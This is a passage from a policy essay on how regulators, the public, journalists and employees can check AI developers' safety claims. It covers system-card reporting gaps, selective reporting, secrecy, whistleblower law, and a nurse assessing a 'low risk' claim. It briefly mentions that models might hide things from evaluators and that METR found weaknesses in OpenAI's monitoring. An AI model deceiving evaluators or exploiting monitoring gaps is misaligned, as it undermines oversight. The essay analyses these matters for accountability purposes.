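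The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate models, but there are few of them and many have worked with the companies. METR, for example, already has a contract with the AI Office, so an official could end up paying METR to check a developer's claim that METR had already assessed. The AI Office needs enough specialists of its own to notice this and to judge whether the second assessment adds anything.

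Officials may not listen to their own specialists. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statistical reviewers and nearly all its outside advisers thought the evidence too weak. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close work with the manufacturer. Officials can come to share a company's hopes for its product after months of meetings, even if nobody offers them money or a job. Publishing the reviewers' disagreement, as the FDA did, at least lets outsiders see that the decision was disputed.

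A small agency can leave many ability tests to good verifiers, as long as it rechecks a random sample of the tests using the raw attempts. For routine facts, such as the date a company began training, it can rely on signed statements backed by penalties. Its own inspectors should concentrate on claims that could lead to catastrophe if false, and on training records, internal incidents and staff warnings, which verifiers may have no legal right to see.

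A good place for regulators to start would be the evidence that developers have removed from public reports. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's October assessment. Where that evidence bears on the company's duties under the AI Act, the Commission could demand it under Article 91 and ask its own experts whether they agree with METR.

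## What the public can check and whom it has to trust

Most people can't demand any evidence from a developer, including what it has redacted. They have the system card, whatever outside evaluators publish and, if the developer sells access to it, the finished model. They can learn more from a system card if the developer describes its tests than if it only gives the scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what a developer should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test, include the threat behind the test, how the testers marked the answers, which version of the model they used, how they elicited its abilities, how human experts did on the same questions,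 and how the developer got from the scores to its conclusion. A system card could satisfy the whole checklist and still describe a bad test, but a specialist would then have enough information to recognize the flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applies STREAM to system cards from that spring. The three, who had also worked on STREAM, chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time and let the companies challenge the grades before publication.

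| System card | Test | Items at least partly reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

A developer that copied the best reporting from all three cards would have covered 16 of 23 items at least partly, eight of them fully. All three cards omitted the other seven. None contained a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated what combination of results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but without a rule for combining the results, a developer can decide that the scores are acceptable after seeing them.

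Small omissions can change how readers interpret a score. In OpenAI's card for o3, the model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. SecureBio published that method after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI was not hiding anything. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest, although the experts had faced the harder format on the virology test.

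Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving and asked for more comparisons. No later STREAM scores appear to be public, so it is hard to say how much better the 2026 system cards are.

A larger study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers AI testing in general, and most of it is not about safety. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a generation setting, was missing for 96.5% of them. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, so a reader usually has no second score to compare with the first. Where several organisations had reported on the same combination, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

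Many developers publish much less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of those models had a published result by the day of release. The companies may have tested the others privately, but the public has no reported results to judge.

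### Results that never appear

A developer can mislead readers with results that are all true, by choosing which tests, runs and versions of the model to report.

A reader could take a card's detailed section on one danger as reassurance about a similar one that was not tested. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risk and included no internal or external tests for chemical risk. If a card does not mention a test, the reader can't tell whether the developer never ran it or ran it and disliked the result.

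Leaving out runs has a similar effect. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on general benchmarks that found companies trying several variants of a model to get a good score, or comparing their model with competitors' outdated scores. They warn that developers could do something similar with safety tests, where they would want a low score instead of a high one. As with the repeated enclave runs described earlier, a developer that ran a test often enough could pass by luck.

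Which version of the model is tested can matter more. Some developers have reported only a model's results with its safeguards on, which are a poor guide to what it could do after someone gets around them. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. If a model refuses 40% of the questions and gets half of the others right, its score is 30% when refusals count as wrong answers and 50% when they are left out. A developer could honestly report either score, but the lower one partly measures the safeguards.

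A developer may also use a model internally for some time before the public knows it exists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. System cards usually come out with the finished model, too late to warn anyone about this earlier internal use.

Medicine has a partial remedy for selective reporting. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Anyone can then compare the register with the published results and ask about missing trials. AI developers could register their planned tests too. If a plan were too sensitive to publish, the developer could publish its hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and later show the plan to an evaluator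 to confirm that it was the original. Testers would still need to add tests when they noticed something unexpected, but they could record when and why.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Full disclosure could help someone build a weapon, put test questions into training data, or give away trade secrets. Some results are also so hard to interpret that a number alone would mislead most people, as the estimates of Sol's time horizon could have.

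But a developer can give the same reasons for withholding weak evidence. If a card omits the elicitation method, the developer may be protecting a trade secret, or its testers may have spent only an afternoon on elicitation. Since outsiders can't tell which, the developer has little incentive to pay for more thorough testing.

Secrecy doesn't easily explain some of the gaps in the 2025 cards. If one company could report an item without apparent harm, its competitors probably could too. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could have copied some of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the human experts' scores, from papers already in print. Even for secret tests, they suggest printing one example without its dangerous parts, such as the name of a virus. One published question would reveal very little of the test to future models.

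When details really are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. A qualified outsider could then examine the elicitation method and confirm that it was sound. Readers would still rely on testimony, but from someone who gains nothing from the release. The statement would also let readers distinguish a developer that is withholding dangerous details from one that has nothing to show, since the second would have trouble getting anyone to sign it.

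### Whether more openness leads to better trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that publishing more information will make people trust institutions more, or make them trust the right ones. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she observed that institutions had become much more open without becoming more trusted. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness can make it harder to decide whom to trust, because a flood of unsorted information confuses people who can't assess it. In her view, people need to be able to question what others tell them and check at least some of it to place trust well.

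A system card can run to hundreds of pages without helping a reader judge whether to trust the evaluation. By O'Neill's standard, disclosing in one sentence that the testers had five days and that the model refused a third of the tasks may be more useful than adding another 50 charts. The reader can question whether five days was enough and ask someone who knows.

In a 2013 talk O'Neill added that people who want trust should give others usable evidence that they deserve it, and can do this by making themselves vulnerable. Her example was the shop where she buys her socks, which will take them back without asking questions. A developer makes itself vulnerable if it lets an evaluator publish whatever it finds, or agrees to compensate customers for a false claim. It then stands to lose something if the testing was poor, whereas adding pages to a system card puts it at very little risk.

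In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen raises a different worry, that openness can make experts worse at their work. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can fully understand. If they have to justify every decision to the public, they may invent simpler reasons, which is the deception O'Neill fears. Or they may limit themselves to decisions they can explain to outsiders, and stop using much of what they know. Nguyen discusses ratings that reward charities for keeping overheads low. Donors understand the measure easily, but a charity may need to spend more on skilled staff to do any good.

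An evaluator who has read thousands of a model's reasoning traces might suspect that the model is hiding something but have no simple number to support the suspicion. If pressed to satisfy journalists, the evaluator might leave the suspicion out and report the refusal rate. A developer could learn to prefer tests that produce clear headlines. METR's time horizon has become well known partly because "11 hours" is easy to grasp, although METR warns that people often misunderstand the measure.

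Nguyen thinks that openness gets in the way of good experts but also exposes bad ones, so he does not conclude that experts should work in secret. He thinks no policy removes this conflict. But it is less severe when the people who read an expert's full reasons are also experts. An evaluator could describe its hunches about reasoning traces to specialists at another organisation, who would know whether to take them seriously.

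The public could get a shorter document designed to answer its own questions. Kalkar and colleagues want a licensed verifier's public statement to follow a fixed format, with a required section on the boundaries of the evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly recommends that evaluators begin by stating the purpose of their work and the uses it is meant to inform. A fixed format would make omissions much easier to spot, because the space for the answer would be empty.

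### People who look on the public's behalf

Most people will never test a model for dangerous abilities, but they benefit if anyone independent can. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured two of the cars on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to about 35 times the US limit. They could do this without Volkswagen's permission because they could test the cars by driving them.

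Outsiders can do the same with an AI model if its developer has published the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai reported no results from hacking benchmarks for its model GLM-5.2, so CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own. It found that the model was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time of its release, though well behind the best closed American models.

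To test a closed model, researchers need an account, which the developer can suspend. Trying to get dangerous answers from the model may also break the developer's terms of use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a 2024 proposal for safe harbours, under which developers would promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. Without that promise, a cautious university may tell its staff not to run such tests. Evaluators usually work with the developer's agreement. Of the six latest model evaluations on METR's list, only the one of DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement.

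Journalists seldom have the skill to repeat a test, but they can compare what different parties have written, find witnesses and obtain documents. Transformer's report on Sol brought METR's three estimates to readers who would never have opened METR's own post. Legal requests for records can help with government secrets. The group Protect Democracy requested documents on the secret US framework for testing AI models and sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the group received 132 pages, though Marcus thought they revealed very little. Freedom of information law does not apply to private companies, so nobody can use it to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for their test logs.

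### What happens after a bad finding

Outsiders who discover a danger can publish it, but the public also needs to know whether the developer did anything about it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tried to find out from public records. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings in them.

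Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged 179 findings to be significant risks, using criteria they had set in advance. They then looked for a specific, proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, the company had to document the response publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

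Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response, either without announcing the fix or without crediting the evaluator. For example, METR found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched those affecting its current system, and that METR said it had not checked this. If OpenAI never announced the patches itself, the study would not count them as a response.

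The 25 documented responses, or 14%, are therefore a minimum. If companies quietly fixed half of the other problems, the true figure would be about 57%. No one outside the companies can tell whether it is closer to 14% or 100%. The study does show that a member of the public who reads about a serious flaw will usually be unable to find out whether the company has fixed it. Documented policy responses from governments were not much more common, covering 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

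This kind of silence is much rarer in transport. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Under such a rule, an AI developer could still reject a recommendation, perhaps with good reason, but the public would know that it had.

A reader who sees the words "independently tested" can infer that someone outside the company ran at least one test on some version of the model. The tester may have found nothing, a serious flaw that the developer has since fixed, or one that is still there. To know which is true, the reader needs the tester's findings and the developer's response to them.

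### When employees contradict the company

Employees have often seen what no outsider can, and in 2026 several publicly disagreed with their companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

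How much weight these statements deserve depends on the subject. Robinson was unusually well placed to know how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, and can speak about them as a witness. Coxon was in a position to see how Anthropic makes decisions, but can offer only an informed forecast about human extinction, which readers should compare with those of other experts. A general complaint about a company's culture says little about whether a particular test was sound, but it is a reason to ask harder questions about all the company's tests.

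A departure without an explanation is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year without any public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. People leave jobs for many reasons, and outsiders can only guess at hers.

The silence of employees who stay is not strong evidence either, because they have salaries, friends and often valuable shares to lose. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story appeared. Until then, readers who took former employees' silence as a good sign would have been misled, because they didn't know about the requirement. Critics can have interests too, such as a grievance or a job with a rival,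 so each side's claims need evidence beyond its own word.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni shows how hard this support can be to find. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

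Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported more details, which EconoTimes summarises. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not publicly said what information the researchers shared.

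Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a messaging rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone whose contacts it did not mind. The public doesn't know what was in the messages or whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for using Signal in the same way, so neither the dismissals nor OpenAI's statement proves whether the company was hiding a danger. The disappearing messages make it harder for the researchers to clear themselves, and OpenAI's silence about the details makes its accusation harder to test.

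Evaluators' staff also know things they can't tell the public. METR's confidentiality policy tells employees to use only public information when commenting on AI companies. It also warns them against confirming that they lack access to a model, because people could then work out which models they do have. These rules help METR get access, which it could lose by breaking them. But they also mean that when a METR employee says nothing alarming about a company in an interview, listeners can't infer anything about what METR has seen there.

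### What the law protects

Employees are more useful as witnesses if companies can't punish them for speaking. California's SB 53 bars developers of advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects employees even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. If a dismissed employee shows in court that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

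The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may fall outside it. The law also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Neither an evaluator such as METR nor a newspaper is on the list. A safety researcher who told METR about a danger might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even if METR was better able to understand it.

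Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, give employees who use it monthly updates, and pass the concerns to their directors every quarter. This process can solve a problem, but the public will not learn that there was one. In July 2025, before the law passed, OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

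European law goes further and can protect someone who goes to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A whistleblower must usually report the problem to the authorities first and wait for them to act, but someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation, can go public at once. However, developers do much of their research in California, where most workers can't count on European law.

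A law can't make an employee's allegation true, so readers still need to know what the employee saw and whether anyone has confirmed it. Reporting to the attorney general helps because investigators can subpoena the records that would show whether the allegation is true.

### Reading that a model "poses low risk"

Suppose a nurse reads in a newspaper that a new AI model "poses low risk" and that outsiders have tested it. The nurse's hospital is considering using the model to summarize patients' notes. The nurse can't run tests, but has half an hour and the model's system card.

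The nurse starts by looking up who tested the model. In this invented case, "low risk" is the developer's own conclusion. An outside laboratory tested only the model's hacking skills, so for biological weapons, deception and every other danger in the card, the nurse has only the developer's assertion. The laboratory has published good work before and takes no money from the developer, which is some reason to believe its findings about hacking.

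The laboratory had access to an earlier checkpoint for six days, with the safeguards on, and the model refused a fifth of the tasks. The card gives the score but not the token budget. The laboratory may have shown that the model could score at least this high, but it could not have shown that the released version cannot score higher.

The nurse then looks for the laboratory's own report, because the developer chose which sentence to quote from it. According to the report, the developer could remove confidential information but could not change the conclusions. Within five minutes, the nurse finds a sentence the developer did not quote, which states that six days were too few to rule out more serious abilities. This changes what "independently tested" means here more than any chart in the card does.

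Finally, the nurse asks who would be held responsible for a mistake. Nobody has signed the card by name, and the laboratory warns readers not to rely on its work when deciding whether to use the model. If the company lied about a catastrophic risk, California could fine it, but the fine would not help the hospital.

The word "low" is also vague. The developer might use it for a one in 1,000 chance of disaster when the nurse takes it to mean one in a million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on how clearly they defined the level of risk they would accept, and none reached 25%. Many of the companies' risk thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

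After half an hour the nurse could rewrite the newspaper's sentence to say that the developer thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and that a competent laboratory that briefly tested an earlier version for hacking could not rule out more serious abilities. That is too little to settle whether the model is safe for the world, so the nurse can reasonably suspend judgement and hope that a regulator is asking for the logs. It also has no bearing on whether the model will leave a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary. The hospital can check that itself by having the model summarise a few hundred old records and asking staff to compare the summaries with the originals.
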